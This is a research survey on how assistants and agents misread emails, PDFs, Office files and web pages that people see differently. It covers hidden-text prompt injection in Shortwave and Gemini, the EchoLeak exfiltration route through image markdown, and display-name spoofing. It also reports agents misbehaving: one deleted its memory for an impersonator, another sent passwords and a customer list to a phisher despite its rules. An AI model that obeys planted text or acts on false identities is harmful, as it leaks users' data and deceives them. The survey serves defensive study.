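| Go SDK, letter case | GitHub 7.0, Red Hat 7.2, GitLab 9.1 | Letter case; interpretation conflict | CISA recorded none |
| Go SDK, null character | GitHub 8.2 | Vulnerable dependency; interpretation conflict | Advisory mentions none |
| Envoy AI Gateway | GitHub "moderate", GitLab 3.7 | Letter case | Demonstration in a test setup |
| LangChain, first flaw | GitHub 9.3 | Loading of untrusted data | CISA recorded a proof of concept |

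The Envoy flaw has the lowest score, even though Doyensec showed a complete bypass of a guard. The categories are also a misleading guide to how common such flaws are. "Interpretation conflict" is the closest match to a parser differential, but only the two Go SDK advisories use it, so a count based on that category would miss both Envoy and LangChain.

Doyensec found all three MCP flaws, and a Cyata researcher found the first LangChain flaw, so the list partly reflects where these two companies looked. Cyata, which sells tools for overseeing agents, reports that LangChain had been downloaded about 847 million times by late December 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many applications used the vulnerable features or exposed them to an attacker.

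None of the advisories reports that anyone was harmed, but this is weak evidence that nobody was. CISA made its proof-of-concept entry for LangChain, in MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), about 16 hours after the record was published. It made its entry for the first Go SDK flaw equally soon after that record was published, so neither entry can rule out later attacks. An attack through Envoy AI Gateway would also be hard to find afterwards, because the server's log would contain an ordinary, valid tool call. An operator would have to compare that log with the guard's to notice the change.

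## Reported cases in email assistants

The flaws in MCP software and LangChain were disagreements between pieces of ordinary code. In an email assistant, how the language model reads a message also matters, because the user learns from the model who wrote the message and what it contains. Since 2025, researchers have reported several cases in which an assistant's account of an email differed from what mail code had verified or from what a person could see.

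### What identifies a sender

*Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020), a study of how mail systems verify senders, describes two main places where an email names its sender. The first is the envelope address, which the sending server gives the receiving server during delivery and recipients don't usually see. The second is the From header, which names the author and appears in mail programs. Besides the address, the header often contains a free-text display name, such as "Harbour Guesthouse, Bookings" in Ana's confirmation.

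Email's original design verified neither, so any computer on the internet could pose as any sender. Mail systems now use three additional checks:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as harbour.example, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks that the message came from a listed server.
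- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature that covers the body and some of the headers. The receiving server verifies it with a public key from the domain named in the signature.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the From header, which neither SPF nor DKIM does alone. It checks whether the domain in the From address matches one that SPF or DKIM verified. One match is enough. If there is none, the receiving server follows the domain owner's policy, which may be to reject the message.

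DMARC verifies only the domain. The part of the address before the @ sign depends on the sender's mail provider, and no check covers the display name. A stranger could register a new domain, set up all three checks correctly, and write to Ana as "Harbour Guesthouse, Bookings". The message would pass because it came from the stranger's domain. Not all mail systems enforce DMARC, so *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) treats forged addresses as a problem that mail programs still have to handle.

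Assistants usually reach a mailbox through a connector, a program that fetches messages for the model. *Your AI Just Got Catphished* (Sadek and Kuznetsov, 2025) gives an example of the header lines a model receives: a message number, the date, the From line and the To line. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar record with an ID, sender, subject and body. Neither example includes the results of the three checks.

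| Part of the email | Who sets it | What mail code verifies | What the model receives in these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope address | Sending server | SPF: whether the domain allows that server to send | Nothing |
| From address | Sender | DMARC: whether the domain matches one that SPF or DKIM verified | Plain text |
| Display name | Sender | Nothing | Plain text |
| Body | Sender | DKIM: whether the signed part has changed | Plain text |

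The model thus receives an unverified name next to a domain that mail code may have verified, with nothing to mark the difference.

### Mail programs that disagree about the address

Even the address on an email can be read in more than one way. Chen, Paxson and Jiang tested ten email providers and 19 mail programs, including the providers' own websites, and found 18 types of attack that relied on two components interpreting a message differently. Every provider and program was vulnerable to some of them.

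Five types of attack exploited differences between components of a single mail server. In Gmail, for example, the code that checked signatures and the code that looked up domains handled a null character in a domain name differently, so Gmail showed a forged message as signed by facebook.com. Six of the ten providers were vulnerable to at least one of these attacks.

Eight types exploited differences between the server that verified the sender and the program that displayed it. One of them repeats the From header, much like the repeated key in Ana's theatre order. The email standard allows exactly one From header, but 19 of the 29 servers and programs accepted messages with several. All five servers among those 19 verified the first header. Of the 14 mail programs, 11 displayed the first, two displayed the last and one displayed both. Apple's iCloud server verified the first header, but its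 website displayed the last.

The remaining five types misused genuine DKIM signatures. The From header is the only one the standard requires senders to sign, and some companies signed little else. An attacker could therefore resend a real message from such a company with a new subject line, and the signature would remain valid.

Rewriting messages into a cleaner form did not always help. Fastmail's server tidied up a malformed header as it forwarded a message, and Fastmail's website then displayed a sender that the server had not verified. Envoy AI Gateway had the same kind of flaw with JSON six years later. Chen and colleagues suggested instead that servers pass the verified address directly to mail programs, so that no second program has to parse the header.

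The problem persisted in October 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, published *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* as note VU#517845. The note concerns From headers that contain several addresses, which the standards permit for messages sent on behalf of a group. Many mail programs display only the last address, so someone with an ordinary account at a mail provider could add another person's address, and the provider might sign the message and send it on. CERT/CC advises providers to verify the headers of outgoing mail before signing it.

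The note lists 56 vendors and marks Microsoft as affected, seven as unaffected and 48 as unknown. Fastmail, one of the seven, said it detects such headers and marks the messages for quarantine, although other signals had sometimes overridden the quarantine and let them into the inbox. Google said only that it was planning changes.

CERT/CC also advises users to check a message's original headers to verify who sent it. Someone who reads only an assistant's summary won't see them. The connector also has to pick an address from the From header, and it may not pick the one the mail server verified. Neither the 2020 study nor the CERT/CC note tested assistants, so this risk is an inference from how other mail programs behave.

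### Display names taken for identities

In December 2025, Sadek and Kuznetsov, researchers at the security company Alice, reported a simpler problem. They sent emails from an outside address with an executive's name and what looked like a company address in the display name. Assistants summarized the emails as if the executive had written them.

In this case, the model and the code read the From line differently. Mail code takes the address in angle brackets as the sender, while the assistants took the display name. SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't cover display names, so there was nothing for them to detect, although the article describes the result as bypassing email security. The mistake arose after those checks, when the assistant used the From line to state who was writing.

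The evidence is thin. Sadek and Kuznetsov say they tested "multiple models and connectors" and got the same result every time, but they don't name the models or give the number of trials. They also mention a few cases in which the model detected the odd display name. In those cases, they got the result by adding an instruction to the email, which made the test a prompt injection as well. Alice sells AI security products, and the article ends with the company's security chief recommending an extra layer of control between users and models.

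The researchers blame the model's reasoning, but a connector that passed on only the display name would lead to the same summary. In that case, a small change to ordinary code would fix the problem. If the model had the address and ignored it, the fix is less certain.

In independent tests, Choi and colleagues, an academic team, confirmed a related error in ChatGPT and Claude. When connected to email, both could name a false sender that an attacker had written into the body of a message, whatever the address in the real From header, because the model mistook part of the body for a header field. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the team's reports, which also covered coding and web agents. The email result shows that the error can occur but doesn't include a success rate for either product.

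*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of tests on working agents, looked at display names on the chat service Discord. After one agent refused a researcher, the researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the same channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused again. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its memory files. The agent could evidently use the verified ID, but it didn't do so reliably. Its developers could reduce the risk by putting the owner's user ID in its permanent instructions.

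A third test, described in Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), is harder to interpret. An agent managed a Gmail inbox stocked with invented business data. Someone claiming to be a team leader called Dan emailed from an outside Gmail account to ask for access to a test system, and the agent sent back passwords and keys. In response to another casual request, it sent a list of 247 customers. It failed both times even with strict instructions to verify identities first.

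The agent may have read the address correctly but not acted on it. In its reasoning afterwards, it acknowledged breaking the rule, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the error. Varonis, which sells security products, treats the failure as phishing of an agent, separate from prompt injection. If that is right, a clearer From field would not help unless the agent were also forced to check it.

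Assistants can judge the same email differently each time, so repeated trials matter. Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does It Take to Classify Suspicious Email*, gave three chatbots identical emails and prompts six times. ChatGPT processed every email but scored them very inconsistently. Copilot processed fewer and was more reliable, while Gemini sometimes returned partial or malformed answers. The study covered spotting suspicious email in general, but its results are a reason not to treat a single successful or failed trick as typical. Together, the tests support Alice's claim that assistants can name the wrong sender, but not its suggestion that a false display name works every time.

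### Text that only the model reads

The body of an email can also mislead an assistant. The sender of an HTML message can use colours and font sizes to make some of the text invisible on screen. An extractor that ignores this styling passes the hidden text to the model along with the visible text.

Heinzelmann and Port of the security company ERNW found this problem in Shortwave, a mail program that adds an AI assistant to Gmail accounts. They reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* in September 2025 that the assistant followed instructions the recipient couldn't see. In one demonstration, it defended a phishing email as genuine and disguised where the email's links led. In others, it saved false information to its long-term memory, or copied the contents of a private email into a link that would send them to the attacker when the user clicked it.

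The user didn't have to open the attacker's message, because Shortwave's buttons for organizing the inbox and finding urgent emails both gave the model many messages at once. If the optional web browsing feature was on and the user had turned off its confirmation box, the assistant could send data out without a click.

The first successful instruction was written in visible text. Hiding the text kept the recipient from noticing it, but wasn't why the model followed the instruction. Removing hidden text would therefore not have stopped the prompt injection itself.

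Shortwave confirmed receipt the next day and announced changes about three weeks later. It began showing users exactly what the assistant saved to memory and displaying a link's full address with a warning before opening it. It also limited web browsing to paying customers and told the model to be cautious about hidden instructions. These changes make the consequences easier to see or avoid, but none of the changes that Heinzelmann and Port list removes hidden text before the model reads it.

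A similar report about Google's Gemini had appeared that July. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a submission to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems. The submission involved an email with hidden text, which the user saw only as blank space. When the user asked Gemini to summarise the email, it added a false security warning that looked as if it came from Google and gave a phone number to call.

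Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google responded by updating its models to recognize such instructions and by blocking phishing links. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* says Gemini replaces a suspicious link in a Gmail summary with a notice that the link was removed. Replacing links wouldn't have stopped the demonstrated attack, which used a phone number instead of a link.

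Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before it reaches the model. This is difficult because whether text is visible depends on the whole page. White text is invisible on a white background but readable on a dark one, so a filter that removes all white text would also hide some visible words from the model and create a new mismatch. To match what a person sees exactly, the extractor would have to work out what the renderer displays.

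Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, includes invisible characters that a model can still read as text. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni, a researcher who did the work for the security company FireTail, reports that a calendar invitation could show an ordinary title on the screen while Gemini also received hidden text and used it when telling the user about the event. FireTail found the same problem in DeepSeek and Grok. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it.

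Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reports that text in an email could make Copilot add false security alerts to its summaries. Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, was most struck by how much more convincing the alerts became when they appeared in the assistant's own window.

These reports establish that the attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), an academic study of email agents, found that older, generic prompt injections worked only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time. The researchers also developed a new type of attack that used false information about the state of the mailbox to make harmful actions look like necessary repairs. The low success rates apply to generic attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often an attacker who studies the product would succeed. Controlled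 tests are needed to measure separately how much difference hiding the text makes.

### EchoLeak: a filter and a renderer

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. It combined a prompt injection with a difference in how two programs interpreted the model's answer.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple markup that a renderer turns into formatted text, links and images. A filter was supposed to remove links to outside websites, but Markdown allows more than one way to write a link. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the filter missed a form that the renderer accepted. The filter also missed a form of image markup that the renderer accepted, and browsers load images automatically.

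An attacker could therefore send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, the model could put confidential information into an image's address. The browser would send that information out when it tried to load the image. A second safeguard limited which sites the browser could load images from, but one of the permitted Microsoft services would pass the request on to the attacker.

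The filter played the same role as the guard in the Envoy case. The model wrote the dangerous link, but the filter and renderer would have read the same text differently even if a person had written it. Parsing the text with the renderer's parser before filtering the links would have closed this gap. The model could still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

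Ravia's colleagues at the security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, dates Microsoft's fix to May and public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in the shared catalogue, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

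### Social engineering or design flaw

Vendors have not always accepted that such reports describe flaws in their products. According to BGR, when FireTail reported the invisible characters in Gemini, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and declined to fix it. Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something harmful, such as giving away a password. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes Google as treating this as a problem on the user's side. In 2020, Microsoft had likewise disregarded the report from Chen and colleagues because the attacks relied on social engineering.

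A reasonable argument supports this position. Anyone can send a false invitation or choose a misleading display name, and no mail system can prevent every lie. In the Gemini summary case, the user still had to believe the warning and call the number. If vendors treated every convincing falsehood as a security flaw, they could never fix them all.

But phishing advice assumes that people can examine the message. In the case that Microsoft rejected, the server verified one address and the mail program displayed another, so the recipient had no sign that anything was wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that for many of their attacks, even a careful security professional using Gmail couldn't be sure whether a message was forged. Hidden text creates a similar problem because the user sees the false claim only in the assistant's summary, where it appears to come from the vendor.

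EchoLeak fits the social engineering view worst, because nobody had to believe anything or click on a link. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. The view has a different problem with the Varonis test, where the attacker did use social engineering but targeted the agent. Training the agent's owner to recognize suspicious emails would not have helped.

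Google's responses are also hard to reconcile. It updated its models after the July report about hidden HTML text, but declined to act on invisible characters a few months later. Both methods give the assistant text that the user can't see and rely on the user believing the result. Three competing assistants resisted the invisible characters, which suggests that a defence was practical, but either their code may have removed the characters or their models may have ignored them.

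Researchers tend to call these problems design flaws. Ravia applies the term to EchoLeak and says other assistants share the weakness. Sadek and Kuznetsov call the display name problem a "fundamental failure in the trust model". The description fits EchoLeak well because Microsoft was responsible for both the filter and the product that displayed the link. It also fits the Gemini summaries because Google runs the mail service, the renderer and the assistant.

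Fault is harder to assign when different companies supply the parts. Mail.ru, a Russian provider, told Chen and colleagues that it couldn't control how other companies' mail programs displayed senders. It said it would consider blocking ambiguous addresses in future, but that this wasn't feasible at the time because too many legitimate messages had unusual headers. The work is divided in the same way when an assistant connects to another company's mailbox. The mail provider verifies the sender, the connector selects the fields, and the model writes the summary. Each company can say that its own part works as intended, even if the summary names the wrong sender.

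The term "design flaw" applies to display names only in a limited sense. The mail code follows the standards, and people also fall for false display names. The assistant errs by stating the name as fact and leaving out the address, which would let the user question it. Its developer could correct that by showing the address in every summary, without having to stop strangers from choosing misleading names.

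Users make some of the relevant decisions too. Fowler (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Agentic Email* that people who let agents handle their email should understand the risks and "bear some responsibility for the consequences". Fowler describes a cautious setup in which the agent can read email but not change it, has no internet connection, and writes proposed replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Plain text prevents anyone from hiding instructions in HTML. The agent can do much less this way, and its summaries could still name the wrong sender. An employee whose company has switched on Copilot may not be able to choose such a setup.

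The sources describe tests and demonstrations, and the case for treating these reports as urgent would be stronger if there were known harm. SC Media reports that Google had seen no sign of anyone manipulating Gemini in the way Figueroa described, and Fowler had heard of no major incident by February 2026. The statements about Gemini and Copilot come from the companies that run them, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check them.

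## Experiments on documents and web pages

Researchers who make their own test files know what a person should see in them, so they can check an assistant's answers without the vendor's records. Most of the recent experiments use documents, which reach a model through the same kind of extractor that delivered the hidden text in the Shortwave and Gemini emails.

### How a file becomes a model's input

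Suppose the Harbour Guesthouse sends Ana's company a quote for a staff retreat as an Excel spreadsheet. Her manager opens it, sees a total of £1,000 and approves it. Ana then gives the file to her AI agent and asks for the total, and it answers £1,000,000. The file stores the larger number with a format that makes Excel display it in thousands. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) uses a similar budget to introduce a study of Office files.

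For the manager, Excel rendered the file as a grid on a screen. For the agent, an extractor turned it into text, roughly as follows:

1. The extractor opens the file. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of linked XML files, which keep the contents apart from the formatting. A PDF is largely a list of commands that draw characters at given positions.
2. It selects which parts to read, such as the main text, the footers or the comments.
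3. It interprets what it finds. This includes decoding characters and, in a few extractors, applying display formats to numbers.
4. It arranges everything in a single sequence, because a model reads text from beginning to end.
5. The agent's software places the text, or some pieces of it, in the model's input with Ana's question.

An extractor and a renderer can select, interpret and order the contents of the same file differently. The extractor may include text that the renderer doesn't show, such as a hidden row in a spreadsheet. It may also omit visible text. For example, some extractors read only the main body of a Word document, so they miss the footers.

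Characters can change during decoding. A PDF stores text as codes, and the renderer draws the font's shape for each code. The extractor instead looks up each code in a separate table, which exists so that people can search and copy the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the table to match the shapes. If the table is missing, extractors guess the characters from other clues, and their results differ.

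Websites can cause a similar problem. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works mainly from screenshots, reports that some sites store digits as unusual characters that only the site's own font displays correctly. On one site, these characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

Reading order matters most for PDFs and slides, which place pieces of text at positions on a page. The file may store those pieces in a different order from the one in which a person reads them. In a two-column price list, an extractor that followed the file's order might put one room next to another room's price.

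An application can avoid text extraction by rendering each page as an image and giving it to a model that reads images. Li estimates that this costs about a hundred times as much as text extraction, which remains the usual method.

### Split-view PDFs

Liu and Ming call a PDF "split-view" if its rendered page and its extracted text have different meanings. In a study published in June 2026, they started with a machine-readable description of the PDF format and used a language model to suggest where programs might differ. They tested 532 groups of variants on real PDF software, and different programs extracted different text from 72 of the groups. Merging those with a common cause left 25 mismatches, which they call extraction gaps.

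Eleven of the gaps involve hidden text. In three, the file supplies the extractor with replacement characters, a feature that has legitimate uses in search and accessibility. Eight depend on unusual or incomplete font data, so extractors have to infer the text. The last three concern reading order.

The researchers ran a small test file for each gap through 16 PDF programs and pipelines, ten of which can both render a page and extract its text. In all ten, the extracted text differed from the rendered page on at least one file. Adobe Acrobat had differences on nine gaps and the open-source library Pdfium on 22. Acrobat's count is low partly because it failed to export any text from some files, and the researchers counted those failures separately.

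To test whether the gaps affected answers, Liu and Ming wrote one-page documents with a false claim or answer that appeared only in the extracted text. They sent the documents to seven commercial services through their APIs and asked for a short summary or a specific answer. They ran ten separate trials for each combination of gap, task and service. The models date from March 2026, and most now have successors.

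The number of gaps that produced a false answer ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A gap counted if it succeeded even once in ten trials, but most results were consistent. In the summary task, 65 of the 69 combinations of gap and service that succeeded at least once did so at least eight times. In the question task, 96 of 100 did. Ten trials leave the exact rates uncertain. Even ten successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 10/(10 + 1.96²), or 72%.

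As a control, the researchers removed the gap from each document and ran 1,260 more trials. None produced the false claim or answer.

Hidden text caused false answers on the widest range of services, but other gaps caused them too. GPT-5.4 gave false answers for all three replacement-character gaps and most of the font gaps, and Alibaba's Qwen-Long gave them for all three reading-order gaps. These files contain no hidden text for a filter to remove.

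The route that a file took to the model often changed the result. This table shows how many of the 25 gaps affected three of the models by each route:

| Model | Developer's API | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 for one page, 21 for 120 pages |

None of the gaps worked on Gemini's web chat in documents of one, 40 or 80 pages. When the researchers added harmless pages to reach 120, with the test page last, 21 gaps worked. The service seems to have read short documents as images and switched to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money. It didn't notify the user of any change.

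Running a model locally didn't remove the problem either. The desktop applications Ollama and LM Studio passed false text to the model for 16 and 17 gaps respectively, because each has its own PDF extractor.

Liu and Ming reported their results to all seven vendors before submitting the paper, but they don't treat the vendors' replies as confirmation. Their files could also help auditors identify which extractor a service uses, which services rarely disclose. Each of the 16 programs and pipelines gave a different result on a four-page test document based on four of the gaps. On a commercial service, other software may alter the text after extraction, so such a test can suggest the type of extractor but not the exact program.

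### Office documents

With Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, an extractor's output can differ from what a person sees in even more ways. Li's study, published in November 2026, first tested ten open-source extractors that AI applications commonly use. Li put unique markers in different places where a file can hold text, which the paper calls channels, and then searched each extractor's output for the markers.

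In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of these, an extractor returned hidden text, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text. PowerPoint extractors mostly added hidden text. Microsoft's markitdown, for example, returned text from nine invisible channels, including hidden slides and speaker notes. Word extractors mostly lost visible text, and two dropped headers, footers and footnotes.

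Some of these counts depend on how one defines the human view. Li treats speaker notes as invisible because the audience of a slide show doesn't see them. But the speaker does, and someone who asks an assistant to help rehearse a talk would want them included.

Extractors also changed visible text. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number instead of the displayed one. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors put the text boxes on a test slide in the wrong order.

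The features that cause these mismatches are common in ordinary files. Li examined 2,229 files from a research collection and national open-data portals. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one, as in the guesthouse's quote. Of the Word documents, 7% contained hidden text and 56% had footers. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations. These features don't always lead an assistant to a wrong answer, because the question may not involve the affected text.

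Li then created five scenarios in which a mismatch would change the answer. The files were all valid, and none contained instructions to the model. In October 2026, Li gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can run their own programs to inspect a file. Each system had ten trials per scenario. Li counted a system as misled in a trial if its answer adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

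| Human view | Extracted text | Misled answers, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No security certification | A false claim of certification | 52 |
| A pump's pressure limit, in the footer | No pressure limit | 46 |
| A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 70 |
| A contractor indemnifies a client | The client indemnifies the contractor | 40 |
| A finding of "authorized" | A finding of "unauthorized" | 49 |

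The files misled the systems in 64% of the 400 trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one scenario. Gemini failed all 50 of its trials and ChatGPT failed 20. Google's coding agent Antigravity did best, with 11 failures, ten of them on the missing pressure limit.

The chat assistants' results are also hardest to interpret in that scenario. Li asked them only to summarize the file, and a short summary might leave out a pressure limit even if the model had received it. Li doesn't report how the eight products handled clean versions of the files. Li also used only a few documents per scenario, so most of the 400 trials are repetitions. They provide stronger evidence that each product handles a file consistently than they do about how often a typical file would mislead it.

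### Web pages

Experiments on web pages have mostly used hidden instructions, so their results depend both on what the model receives and on whether it follows them. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made 282 simple pages, half of which contained an instruction in HTML that a browser doesn't visibly display. One instruction was to write like a pirate. They asked two models to summarize each page and judged by hand whether the instruction had affected the summary.

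It had done so in 41 summaries by Llama 4 Scout (29.29%) and 22 by Gemma 9B IT (15.71%). These percentages are out of 140 altered pages, although the paper elsewhere gives 141. Both models are dated, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

Each model received the full HTML and the visible text together, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an extractor that passes on only the visible text would prevent the effect. The researchers found that summaries of clean and altered pages differed considerably in wording and meaning, but they didn't measure how much two summaries of the same clean page would differ.

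*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) is a newer and much larger study. It analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page for every 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display. Some were meant to manipulate a reputation, and others to protect a site's content or detect AI crawlers.

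Web pages can also mislead a model by accident. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared people's and a language model's answers to the same questions about online shops' privacy policies. In one case, the answers differed because the HTML contained policy text that the displayed page lacked. In others, the model used contact details from a page's header or footer, which weren't part of the policy.

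Sometimes the mismatch begins before an extractor receives the page, because a site can send different pages to different visitors. Chen, Chen and Karray tested this on 4,705 popular sites in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). They requested pages as an ordinary browser and under the names of several AI agents, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for its users. Under ChatGPT's name, they received the same page as the browser from 74% of sites, an altered page from 5% and a refusal from 21%.

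Some of the refusals occurred because the researchers couldn't prove that they were the agent they named. Anthropic's real fetcher retrieved 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Text meant only for AI was rare. Four sites added it to the pages they sent to agents, and one of them, a major news publisher, included sponsored copy from a bank.

The study also includes a baseline of the kind Verma and Yadav lacked. For some models and types of page, answers based on two ordinary browser visits to the same page differed materially up to 25% of the time. The researchers subtracted these differences before attributing any effect to the site's treatment of agents.

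### A correct reading of the wrong text

Commercial assistants don't show the text their models receive, so a false answer could come from the extractor or the model. Li separated the two by giving text directly to three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Li asked the same question whether the text came from a misleading file or a clean one. Li left out the contract scenario because extractors differ in how they order its text.

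All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials of each scenario when given text from the misleading files, and always gave the correct answer when given text from the clean files. The models had read their input correctly, and the disagreement had arisen earlier, between two ordinary programs. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total of 1,000,000 against the individual items, but the figures added up because the extractor had ignored the display format on those numbers too.

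The PDF study also suggests that the errors did not come from poor reading. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ in capability, but the same 15 gaps affected all three. If poor reading had been the cause, the strongest model should have made fewer errors.

A model that resists planted instructions can still accept the false total in the guesthouse's quote, because the quote contains no such instructions. To reject the total, the model would need some sign that a person sees a different number, but the extractor has already discarded the format that would provide it.

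A model can recover that information if it can inspect the file another way. Claude's chat assistant failed 80% of Li's trials, whereas Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, failed 24%. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and examined their parts. In one trial, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. The coding agents that relied on standard extraction, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, failed more than 80% of the time.

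Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and failed every trial. With Grok 4.6, the rendered page was also examined as an image, and no trials failed. Li concludes that success depends on the route a file takes, not on the model. That holds when the route is fixed, but in Notion the choice of model changed the route.

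The human view can also be wrong. If the heading above the guesthouse's total reads "£ thousands", then £1,000 on the screen means a million pounds, and an agent that combined the heading with the stored number would report a billion. If there is no heading, the stored number may be the real price, and Ana's manager may have the wrong price in mind. The human view still matters because it is what the manager approved. A mismatch shows that someone needs to check the file, but not which number is right.

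### Checking or rebuilding the human view

The most direct remedy is to give the model an image of the rendered page. The model then receives only visible text and sees numbers as they appear on the screen. But reading from images introduces other errors. In *Beyond String Matching* (2026), a comparison of tools that extract tables from PDFs, average scores ranged from 2.10 to 9.55 out of 10. Gemini 3 models, which can read images, scored highest, but they still sometimes altered values or attached cells to the wrong headings.

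People and models can also see an image differently. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, notes that faint text remains in a screenshot's pixels even if a user is unlikely to notice it.

A cheaper method is to render only the suspicious parts. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that finds hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages. It first looks for passages that resemble a list of typical prompts, such as a request for a positive review. For each one, it renders that part of the page and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the image. If T is the set of words in the passage and V the set of words that OCR finds, the hidden words are

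Δ = T \ V

which means the words in T that are not in V. The tool raises an alarm if the hidden words overlap with the suspicious phrase. This works however someone has hidden the text, since the tool checks only whether it is visible.

PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 26 of Murray's synthetic documents and in all 113 real ones. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference, a rate of about 0.092%. On a 2021 laptop, it averaged 44 seconds per document in the real set and 68 seconds per conference paper.

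The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of the real documents by searching for typical prompt phrases, some of which are also on the tool's own list. Prompts with unfamiliar wording would have been harder to find and to detect. The tool also misses most of the mismatches that Li and Liu and Ming studied. A false certification claim doesn't resemble a prompt, so PhantomLint would never render it. The tool also doesn't check for visible words that an extractor has dropped, and it can't detect changes in word order because it compares sets of words.

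Detectors that receive only extracted text are at a greater disadvantage. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. Meta's PromptGuard detector, which received only the text, found 25.2% of the instructions in the test set. A new detector that also used the PDFs' structure missed only two of the 973 instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

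These results may not carry over to real documents, because the same software generated the files for training and testing. When the researchers left one method of hiding text out of the training data, the detector scored the altered file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Liu and Ming's scanner looks for PDF structures that can cause a mismatch, whatever the text contains. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 for rendering and OCR. But many harmless files have the same structures. The scanner gave a high-confidence warning about fonts for 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers, and the 30 warnings the researchers checked by hand were all harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for closer inspection, not to block them.

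Li's remedy, Prism, replaces the extractor to prevent the mismatch. The Office standard specifies most of what a person sees, including which text is hidden and how a number appears. Prism applies those rules without rendering the file. It collects the pieces of text, removes those that the normal view hides, applies the display formats, and joins what remains in order. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown. With Prism, Ana's agent would receive the same total her manager saw, 1,000.

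The standard doesn't specify some things, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism renders the file with two programs, has a vision model read both images, and reports any disagreement between the two readings. This step takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents, and almost all presentations would need it.

Prism recovered the human view in all five scenarios. Li also created 28 new files with different wording and values, based on four of the same kinds of mismatch. The three models gave false answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism. Because Li designed both Prism and these files, the results don't show how well Prism would work against an attacker who had studied it.

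Prism can also check another extractor's output instead of replacing it. In this mode it flagged five of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%, though several of the five contained real mismatches. To avoid more false alarms, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it would miss some reordered clauses that the slower rendering step would catch.

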